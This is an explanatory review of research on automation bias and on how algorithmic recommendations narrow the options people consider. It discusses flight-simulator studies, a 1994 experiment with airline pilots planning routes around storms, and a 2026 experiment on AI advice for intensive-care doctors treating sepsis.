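# Automation bias and the narrowing of options when people decide with algorithmic recommendations

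## What automation bias is and how a recommendation can shrink the options

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. The idea comes from 1990s research on cockpit computers. Researchers have since looked for the bias in hospitals, courts and armies, where people use decision-support systems. These systems are software that analyses data and suggests a judgment or action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Examples include a cockpit display that recommends shutting down an engine and a program that suggests a diagnosis from a scan.

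An algorithmic recommendation can harm a decision in two ways that are easy to confuse. The user may accept a recommendation that is wrong. The user may also stop looking for alternatives, whether or not the recommendation is right, and compare one or two options instead of five. Researchers have studied the acceptance of wrong advice for about thirty years, but far fewer experiments have counted the alternatives people consider.

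### Commission, omission and aversion

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how 736 British sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system. Despite substantial evidence against the system, its users found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

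People make an omission error when they fail to act because a system gave no alert. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The driver had ignored several alerts about keeping hands on the wheel, but the software could not warn the driver about the trailer because it had not recognised it.

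Algorithm aversion is the reverse of automation bias. It means rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as a civilian aircraft. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley paired the two failures in 1997 as "misuse" and "disuse". Someone who avoids automation bias doesn't necessarily fall into algorithm aversion and may be using the system well.

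A person who follows a system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in one case out of twenty, but this isn't bias if they had no better information. To show automation bias, an experimenter has to give people access to better information and see whether they use it.

### The 1999 experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) set out to do this in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and error rates.

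Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle using a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

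The aid handled 88 of the 100 events over eight trials correctly. It stayed silent on six, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%). Only one aided student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

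Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their 1999 article that people without automation outperformed people with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events in the NASA report the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on which events they were, since missing six engine fires would be much more serious than missing six map points.

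On average, the aided students guessed that the aid was right 81 or 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They made errors by following it even though they underestimated its accuracy, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the result very well.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. A second crew member reduced neither kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help either. Explaining both errors beforehand, and how to avoid them, cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the usual training to 2.59, but omission errors didn't change.

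Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had five other indicators of an engine fire to check, and they wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough evidence of a fire.

### What later reviews conclude

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

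Published estimates vary widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on the bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which erroneous clinical systems raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82% to 46%, but they were still wrong more often than right.

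According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), researchers who tested systems offering a single recommendation disagree on whether domain experts show automation bias at all. Part of the problem is who participates in the experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The bias seems to be real and common, but a percentage from one of these experiments can't be assumed to apply in a cockpit or a hospital ward.

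### The option set

A person's option set consists of the alternatives they actually weigh before choosing. If a hospital stocks thirty drugs that could treat an infection but the doctor weighs only three, those three are the doctor's option set. Marketing researchers have long used a similar concept, the "consideration set". *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) summarises the usual model, in which consumers first settle on a few products to consider and then choose among them. Online platforms can now use ranking, filtering and sponsored placement to influence which products consumers consider.

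Narrowing happens when a recommendation, or the way a system presents it, leads a person to consider fewer options than they would have without the advice. Even without it, they may have considered only a few, because people such as doctors and shoppers often rule out options on their own.

Narrowing the options can be harmless, as when a list of drugs leaves out twenty that are useless. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* also cites a field experiment by Long and colleagues in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search.

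Narrowing and automation bias can therefore occur separately. A doctor who takes the first drug an extremely reliable system suggests, without considering any others, has narrowed the options but may not be showing automation bias. Another doctor might compare all thirty drugs and still choose the system's wrong recommendation, despite having a laboratory result that contradicts it. This is automation bias without narrowing. The 1999 experiment offers no evidence on narrowing, because each event had one correct response and the students had no range of plans to compare.

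### How the set shrinks

The plainest case is a system that displays only some of the options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that does this on purpose. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the person may choose only from the subset the system shows. A setting controls how many actions the person can choose from, ranging from all of them to only the top-ranked one, which leaves no decision to make.

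Engineers have a standard scale for this. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the widely used version in 2000. The lower end deals with options:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Finds the options and chooses |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses among all of them |
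| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Chooses among the few, or looks further |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts it, or looks elsewhere |

Above level 4 the computer also starts to carry out actions, and at level 10 it decides everything. Level 3 is common in practice. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 systems in which people and software explore data together, and 20 of them offer the user a few options.

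Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects that a single scale implies every gain in automation reduces human control, when designers could aim for a lot of both. The levels are also hard to use for studying narrowing because they describe what the computer suggests, not which options the person considers. A pilot with a level 4 system may still think of four other routes, and a pilot with the full list at level 2 may read only the top line.

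The set of options can also shrink when a person reads only the top line and stops searching once a plausible option appears. Skitka provides indirect evidence for this. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with smoke in the air. The flight computer recommended turning off engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students made this choice 18 times, each time after learning how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, and the average was 0.01. When both sources were visible, people mostly followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator arose because people failed to check the other sources, rather than because they checked them and discounted what they saw.

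These emergencies were imagined, involved no joystick task, and concerned checking information more than comparing plans. Still, the same habit would plausibly cut short a search for options. Advice may also have an effect earlier. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, raises the possibility that an early suggestion changes how people understand the problem by drawing their attention to particular students or goals. They would then never think of options that fit a different understanding of the problem.

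Finally, an organisation can leave every option on the screen but make all but one harder to choose. An employee who departs from the software's recommendation may have to write a justification, get a supervisor to sign it, and take the blame alone if things go badly. Even a little extra effort seems to matter. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, and participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. The task itself required the effort, so the result applies to organisations only by analogy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists organisations that treat AI as authoritative among the causes of overreliance, because they give staff the impression that oversight is unnecessary. Organisations also have a choice about their rules. Kahn and colleagues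 found in 2024 that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their training, doctrine and procedures.

The right remedy depends on which of these is the cause. Displaying more options helps if the screen was hiding them, but not if the person stops at the first good answer, or sees a better option and doesn't dare to take it.

### Measuring narrowing

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow, is the easiest figure for organisations to collect, but it is a poor guide even to influence. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person who agrees with a recommendation may have chosen the same thing without it. To find out, an experimenter needs the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. These still don't record what else the person considered.

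In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 ambulance dispatchers use software to choose a route to a hospital. Each dispatcher has eight routes, and the software recommends one. In both groups, 70 people accept the recommendation and 30 choose another route.

In group A, the 70 people who accept the recommendation open only that route on their screens, and the 30 who decline open three routes each. That makes 70 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 160 routes, or 1.6 per person. In group B, those who accept open four routes and those who decline open five, which makes 70 × 4 + 30 × 5 = 430, or 4.3 per person. The acceptance rate is 70% in both groups, and if the 30 who decline also choose the same routes in both, every measure based on final choices will be identical. But if the recommended route floods, most of group B will already have looked at three others, while most of group A will have looked at none.

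So the most direct measure is the number of alternatives people explore. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes one way to get it, a game by Callaway and colleagues in which people choose among baskets of prizes and spend two points on each cell they uncover. The game records which cells they inspected. A suggestion appears either at the start or after the player has picked a basket. The early suggestion could cut a search short, while the late one widens the choice by adding a sixth basket to the original five.

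Counting the options people try over time also helps avoid mistaking a faster decision for a narrower search. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) tracks these options turn by turn as people negotiate with an AI over seven issues. Without decision support, they explored little at the start and converged around turns 12 to 15; with it, they explored earlier and converged around turns 10 to 13. Such counts can miss options that people consider but don't try, as when an experienced dispatcher weighs a familiar route without opening it.

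Another measure is the variety of final choices across a group. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) showed every participant all 150 options, varied only whether their order was random or set by ChatGPT, and measured how distinctive and diverse the selections were. Falling variety is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that any one person considered fewer options, since a hundred people could each compare all of them and agree on the best.

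Researchers can also measure how far the final choice is from the recommendation. For numerical answers, they often use the weight of advice, which runs from 0, when a person keeps their own estimate, to 1, when they adopt the advice in full. A person may choose something close to the recommendation whether or not they looked at other options, so this distance is most useful alongside a record of what they looked at.

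Most experiments are designed in a way that makes narrowing hard to see. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could revise. This design is good for detecting whether advice changes an answer, but participants have already done their searching by the time they see the advice, so it has little left to cut short. In the experiment with trainee teachers, judging first also made people less susceptible to misleading advice. Narrowing is more likely to show when the recommendation is there from the beginning, as it was for some of the airline pilots in a 1994 experiment on planning a route around bad weather.

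## Airline pilots shown a computer's suggested route

Airline crews often have to change their route in flight because a storm has moved or grown. They pick a new path along jet routes, the fixed airways that join navigation points, and usually have a great many paths to choose from. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this task to 30 airline pilots to find out how a computer-generated plan changes the routes a pilot looks at. They recorded the routes each pilot worked out as well as the one he chose, so their experiment tests the narrowing of options more directly than most.

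The pilots were all men from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent three hours on the study, about half of it learning to use a program called the Flight Planning Test Bed. One of its two screens showed a map with radar, winds and weather fronts, both current and forecast for an hour ahead. The other let pilots compare the arrival time, remaining fuel and distance for up to four routes. The pilots thought aloud while they worked.

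The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. With the sketching version, a pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the program filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. With the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and opened each problem with a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. These pilots also saw a note that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

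All three groups could see the same weather and draw the same routes, so a suggestion could have narrowed pilots' options only by changing how they searched.

### When the suggestion was good

All 30 pilots began with a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, with a solid line of thunderstorms across its path. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb to only 33,000, so the pilots had to go around. All of them went north. Nine of the ten on-request pilots and nine of the ten automatic pilots took the route the computer suggested. Only two of the sketching pilots drew that route, which gives an idea of how often pilots would choose it without help. Six others went further north and left more room between themselves and the storm.

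The groups also searched for routes differently. Four of the ten sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm in detail, and none of the other 20 did. If the version of the program made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in a hundred. Six of the ten sketching pilots worked out more than one route, whether or not the routes were on the same side of the storm, compared with one of ten in each of the other two groups.

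One pilot in the on-request group looked at the radar, decided to go north and asked the computer for a route. "That looks like about what I would have in mind," he said, and he accepted the route after checking the weather, time and fuel. A pilot in the automatic group talked about the winds on a southern route but never drew it, so these counts leave out some of what the pilots considered.

The extra searching didn't produce clearly better routes on this flight. Layton and colleagues judged all the northern routes reasonable, and two sketching pilots left the original route too late, which wasted fuel. So the Portland flight shows narrowing but not automation bias, because the computer's suggestion was decent.

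The suggestion helped on the next flight, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. Another line of storms blocked the way. The northern route had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds, but the southern part of the storm line looked smaller, which made a southern route tempting. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the on-request group went north, compared with six in the sketching group. The four in the sketching group who went south used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

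This was partly because three sketching pilots never looked at the wind map. Seven of the ten on-request pilots didn't look at it either, but most of them ended up on the better side of the storm because the computer's route went that way.

Looking at more options didn't always help. Eight pilots in the sketching group worked out routes on both sides of this storm, compared with five in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. At least two of the four sketching pilots who went south had therefore also worked out a northern route, yet they still picked the worse one. In a longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues found that the differences in exploration on this flight were not statistically significant.

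### When the suggestion was poor

The researchers included a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because they knew the computer would handle it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some of them 43,000 feet high. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. The route was clear according to the forecast, which the program treated as certain. But summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown together and closed the gap. A pilot who told the route-finder to allow light turbulence and precipitation got a western route instead, which the researchers considered much better.

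Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group, who had drawn it without any suggestion. Smith and McCoy (1991) write in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the experiment, that the four pilots in the automatic group later concluded it was a very poor choice. This makes the result more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the researchers' opinion of the route. The pilots knew enough to see what was wrong with the plan but didn't use that knowledge when they chose it.

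Nine of the ten pilots given automatic suggestions explored routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched routes and three of those who requested suggestions. At least three of the four who accepted the poor suggestion must therefore have seen an alternative.

The researchers describe how one pilot came to choose the computer's route. He first compared it with the original route, before looking at the weather. He then drew a western route and checked it for turbulence. The display showed predicted moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected that route and went back to the computer's eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route after all.

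Layton and colleagues found the same sequence in several pilots in the automatic group and identified two mistakes in it. First, the pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion, turbulence, without weighing it against the route's advantages. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this strategy "elimination by aspects" in 1972. It saves effort when there are many options, but these pilots had noticed only two plausible ones, so rejecting one meant accepting the other. Their second mistake was to take the eastern route by default, without asking what would happen to it if the forecast was wrong.

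The comparison also favored the eastern route. The computer had found that route by excluding all forecast turbulence, so it was bound to look good on the turbulence display. But the route left little margin for error in the forecast, and the program had no display for that.

An on-request pilot faced much the same choice and handled it better. He asked the computer for a route with no turbulence, got the eastern one, and drew a western route to compare with it. He too found moderate turbulence on the western route, but he treated it as a problem he could fix and raised the altitude of the affected stretch to avoid it. He then tried another version of the western route, studied how the weather was developing, and chose the western route he had drawn first, knowing he might have to change it later.

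Considering other routes and then falling back on the computer's suggestion is different from never looking past it. A researcher who only counted the routes on each pilot's screen would conclude that the automatic group had searched well. To catch the problem, the researcher also needs to know why the pilot rejected each alternative and whether he tested the computer's route in the same way.

### Planning one leg at a time

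Layton and colleagues also wanted to explain why so many sketching pilots had kept further from the storm on the Portland flight. Their explanation starts with DPR, a navigation point north of the storm where a pilot could begin turning south towards the destination or stay north for another leg.

Pilots who sketched their own routes had to make this choice themselves, because they built the route one leg at a time. To pick the next point, they zoomed in on that part of the map, and at that scale they could see that the southern leg ran close to the forecast storm. Choosing between the two legs gave them a reason to ask what would happen if the storm moved further north or east than predicted. Those who asked this took the northern leg, and one wondered aloud how much further north they could go.

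Of the 20 pilots who had the route-finder, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map, often without displaying the jet routes. The route cleared the storm on that map, and its time and fuel figures were good. These pilots had no need to zoom in on DPR, because the computer had already made the choice there.

Smith and colleagues describe this as an effect on two stages of planning, generating options and evaluating them. The stages are connected because a pilot who doesn't have to build a route misses the information he would have come across while building it, and so has less to go on when he judges the computer's route. Narrowing can therefore lead to automation bias even when the pilot fully intends to check the suggestion.

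This is why the researchers call "overreliance" a shallow label. It means that pilots followed the computer more than they should have, but it doesn't explain why, and it gives a designer little idea of what to change. A warning is the obvious remedy if pilots trust the computer too much, but if they never see how close the route runs to the storm, the display needs to change. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator, which is some reason to prefer changing the display.

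"Commission error" still accurately describes what happened on the San Antonio flight, whatever the cause. Four pilots in the automatic group acted on bad advice when they had better information a few clicks away.

The leg-by-leg explanation calls for caution, though, because the researchers worked it out after the event. They had predicted in general terms that pilots who received suggestions would think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't expected this to matter on the Portland flight. They admit that they had also overlooked the uncertainty in that forecast, much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

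Planning one leg at a time can also go badly wrong, because drawing a route by hand makes a pilot look closely at each leg, and he can lose track of the route as a whole. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route to San Antonio headed from Pueblo for Amarillo because it was further from a storm, then picked Wichita Falls. Each step looked sensible, but together they took him between the two severe storms, and he never compared going east with going west. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm area and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

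### How much the numbers can support

The last problem was an isolated storm near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The computer suggested passing to the north, which saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel. But the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots normally pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra fuel, and the researchers don't say either group was wrong.

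The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in the sketching, on-request and automatic groups, in that order.

| Flight | Explored more than one direction | Took the computer's route, or its side of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4, 0, 0 | 2, 9, 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8, 5, 4 | 6, 9, 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio (poor suggestion) | 5, 3, 9 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6, 5, 9 | 5, 5, 7 |

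The automatic group explored less than the sketching group on two flights and more on the other two. The San Antonio difference is statistically significant and the New Orleans one isn't. So the experiment doesn't support a general rule that suggestions narrow the search. Plausibly, pilots stop early when a suggestion looks obviously fine, as it did on the Portland flight, and keep looking when the weather worries them. The way of counting may also overstate how much the automatic group explored. The computer had already supplied a route in one direction, so a pilot in that group probably had to add only one of his own, while a sketching pilot had to draw two.

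The result that gets the most attention, the choice of the poor route to San Antonio, is statistically weak. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. Applying the chi-square test they use elsewhere to the counts of 1, 3 and 4 out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly three experiments out of ten. Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one. If a second sketching pilot had drawn the eastern route, the ratio would have been two.

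The counts also changed between reports. In December 1991, before the last few pilots had taken part, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots in the automatic group had chosen the poor route, along with one of seven in the sketching group and none of nine in the on-request group. By 1994 the on-request figure was three of ten. Adding one pilot can't raise the count from zero to three, so the researchers must have reclassified some routes or changed which pilots they counted. The 1994 paper doesn't explain the difference. Unrequested suggestions looked far more harmful than requested ones in the earlier figures, but the two groups differ by only one pilot in the final figures.

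The experiment cannot show whether a suggestion does harm because it arrives before the pilot has thought about the problem. No group planned a route first and then saw the computer's suggestion, and the sketching pilots never saw one. Their results could reflect the lack of an early suggestion, the work of drawing, or both.

The results are also harder to interpret because all the pilots solved the problems in the same order. The automatic group had received two good suggestions before the poor one, which may have taught them to trust the computer, as ten correct suggestions may have done for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

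None of this undermines the Portland result, where the gaps between the groups were large and appeared in both the search for routes and the choice of one. The San Antonio flight is more useful for showing in detail how experienced pilots talked themselves into a bad route than for estimating how often this happens.

### The 1997 paper on brittleness

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and help reroute them. The NASA report on this second round, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes it as identical apart from the participants.

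*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) combines the two rounds, with 57 people in total. The 30 pilots appear to be the same ones as in 1994, so only the dispatchers are new evidence. The researchers use "brittleness" to mean a system's tendency to fail in situations that its designers didn't anticipate or left out to keep the system simple. The route-finder was brittle because it ignored the uncertainty in the forecast.

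The researchers conclude that a suggestion made early in a person's work on a problem can change how the person sees the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. This is a problem for the usual safeguard against brittle software, which is to leave the final decision to a person, because an early suggestion makes that person's judgment less independent of the software.

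In the 1997 research, Smith's team found that the program improved people's routes on average but occasionally made them worse, according to *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, who later built a planning tool for military analysts. The harm seemed to be smaller when people had explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution. The experiment on trainee teachers suggested the same.

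Removing the route-finder as a remedy would have significant drawbacks. On the other three flights, every route the pilots chose was acceptable, whichever version they used, but those who sketched their routes sometimes wasted fuel and time. The pilots also liked the program.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest that it warn the pilot about routes that pass too close to a developing storm, or leave those routes out. They didn't test either idea, and they point out that pilots might fixate on the routes the computer shows and miss a better one. A later experiment with intensive-care doctors treating sepsis compared suggesting one treatment with suggesting several.

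## Intensive-care doctors given one treatment or several

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether doctors choose better treatments when they see several suggestions from an AI instead of one. They asked 228 critical-care doctors in the United States to choose treatments for patients in difficult written cases. They randomly assigned each doctor to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Doctors chose best with the single recommendation, although earlier research had led the team to expect that the less directive formats would protect doctors from bad advice.

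In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids, with vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or with both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Some patients later need diuretics, which make the body shed fluid. Guidelines cover the simple cases well, but experienced doctors disagree about how to treat patients who also have heart failure or damaged kidneys.

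### The treatments and the scoring

The researchers arranged the treatments in a grid of twelve combinations. Each paired one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with one of three vasopressor choices (none, one, or several). Doctors could also pick from a few conditional plans, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond, so each case had 14 to 16 possible answers.

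The AI chose only among the twelve combinations. It looked up the 100 most similar patients in a database of hospital records, worked out the death rate after each treatment, and recommended the treatment with the lowest rate. On the records of 6,928 patients it hadn't seen before, its recommendations scored better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared among complicated patients on three of the researchers' four measures of complexity. The researchers still picked six complicated cases for the experiment, because doctors most want help with such cases.

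Five specialists, each with at least 15 years in intensive care, rated every treatment for every case without seeing the AI's advice. A score of 1 meant the treatment would most likely harm the patient, and 7 meant it would most likely help. The researchers used the median rating unless the ratings were more than three points apart, in which case the panel discussed the treatment and agreed on a score. This happened for 28 of the 88 treatments. The highest-scoring treatment in each case counted as optimal, and because of ties some cases had as many as four. In at least one case the highest score was only 5, so a treatment could count as optimal even if the panel had doubts about it.

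Each doctor read four of the six cases and could go on to the other two. One randomly chosen case had no AI advice, and the doctor's decision on that case served as the unaided comparison.

### How good the choices were

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
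| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from unaided decisions, though the single recommendation came closest to significance (p = 0.077). It did significantly better than the format giving options to avoid, but its lead over the format giving options to consider could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point scores, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. The planned analysis gives the same pattern, although the single recommendation's lead over the options to avoid is only just significant (p = 0.049). Another model in the supplement adjusts for the quality of the advice and counts a treatment as good enough if it scored at least 6 or was the best available. In this model, doctors given a single recommendation did do better than unaided doctors, with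 about 2.3 times the odds of a good-enough choice. That is a reason to run a larger trial, but one favourable result among several analyses isn't enough to conclude that the AI helped.

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that doctors resisted a lot of poor advice, and is not evidence that the AI helped them. The lower figure comes from a simulation of doctors who always agree with the recommendation, whereas 73% of the real doctors chose something else. Unaided doctors also did much better than 31.8%.

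### What happened to the variety of treatments

About 38 doctors decided each case without advice, and together they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. This figure measures how much doctors differ from one another, and any one of them may have weighed only two treatments.

Both kinds of positive advice made doctors more likely to choose the treatments they named. Doctors chose the AI's recommended treatment 8.0% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 26.8% of the time when they saw it. For treatments on the list of options to consider, the share rose from 15.6% to 38.5%. The list's starting share is higher because the list covers two or three squares of the grid instead of one. The list also produced a slightly larger increase, 22.9 percentage points against 18.8, but that increase was spread across two or three treatments.

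Doctors' choices also clustered more closely when they saw advice. Without advice, 58.7% of choices were neither the treatment the AI would have recommended nor next to it on the grid, compared with 40.0% among doctors who saw the recommendation. For the list, the equivalent share fell from 37.3% to 25.4%.

The supplement by Sivaraman and colleagues gives the change in each treatment's popularity in each case, but neither it nor the paper reports how many different treatments doctors chose with the AI's help. That number could have stayed at 7.7 even if choices became more concentrated, because a treatment picked by one doctor counts as much as one picked by twenty. A fair comparison would also have to account for group size, since a larger group of doctors will choose more different treatments by chance. The individual responses are public, so someone could make this comparison.

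The supplement does show that a recommendation can make treatments other than the recommended one more popular. One patient, whom the researchers called Margaret Kim, was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, very low blood pressure and faint crackling in her lungs. Among doctors who saw the single recommendation for her, a conditional plan for starting a vasopressor became 24 percentage points more popular. The AI couldn't have recommended that plan, because its twelve combinations didn't include conditional plans.

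An earlier experiment measured variety directly and found that advice doesn't always make doctors' prescriptions more alike. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis patients. Doses became more varied when the advice was to give more than doctors usually gave, and less varied when it was to give less. The same happened when the advice came from other doctors' prescriptions. The researchers don't explain the pattern. Some doctors may follow a high recommendation while others ignore it, which would spread the doses out. A low recommendation would have less room to do this because doses can't go below zero.

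### Moving one square away from bad advice

The doctors who saw the single recommendation often chose a treatment adjacent to it on the grid, meaning one that differed by one step in either fluid or vasopressors and matched on the other. For example, if the AI recommended no fluid and no vasopressor, giving no fluid and one vasopressor was an adjacent choice.

How often doctors chose an adjacent treatment depended on the quality of the recommendation. The share fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it when the recommendation was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise isn't statistically significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts is. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They interpret it as doctors thinking again when a recommendation conflicts with their own view, then moving part of the way towards it. Doctors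 tended to accept the AI's plan for fluid and change its plan for vasopressors.

The same team had heard doctors reason like this in an earlier study. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians in specialist intensive-care training to think aloud while they treated four of the same patients. For one patient, a woman with pneumonia and falling blood pressure, the AI proposed adding a second vasopressor. Several doctors agreed that she might need it eventually but wanted to wait. One would give fluids first and add the drug only if the fluids didn't work.

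Adaptation helped in the larger experiment because, when the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. The same habit would do harm if the AI were badly wrong, since a doctor who moves halfway towards a terrible plan may still choose a bad treatment.

Doctors still made commission errors. Recommending a treatment increased its popularity about as much when the treatment was poor as when it was good, so some doctors followed bad advice, although others adjusted it.

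The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the evidence on overall quality. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain a result they already had. They compared different groups of doctors and didn't record what each doctor planned before seeing the advice, so they can't tell a doctor who moved towards the recommendation from one who had already planned the adjacent treatment. The reported averages also imply that the single recommendation was good in only about two of the six cases, so the contrast between good and poor advice depends heavily on a few patients.

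### Why the list didn't protect doctors' judgment

Doctors followed poor lists too, even though a list of two or three treatments has a better chance of including a good one and still leaves the doctor to choose. When the list was poor, 17.8% of doctors who saw it chose a treatment on it, compared with only 1.8% of unaided doctors. Those who saw it also showed no clear shift towards adjacent treatments, although these were more often optimal than more distant ones. When the AI's list of options to avoid included a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing any treatment on that list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

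Sivaraman and colleagues think the reason is that a single recommendation is quick to understand, which leaves doctors more attention for the patient than making sense of several options does. The doctors' comments give this some support. Five of the six doctors who complained that the options contradicted each other had seen the list of options to consider, and five of the seven who wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient had seen the single recommendation. Doctors shown the single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan.

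These numbers are small and come from 158 doctors who left comments. Doctors can also be poor judges of what influences them. In the dosing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said the AI's explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice.

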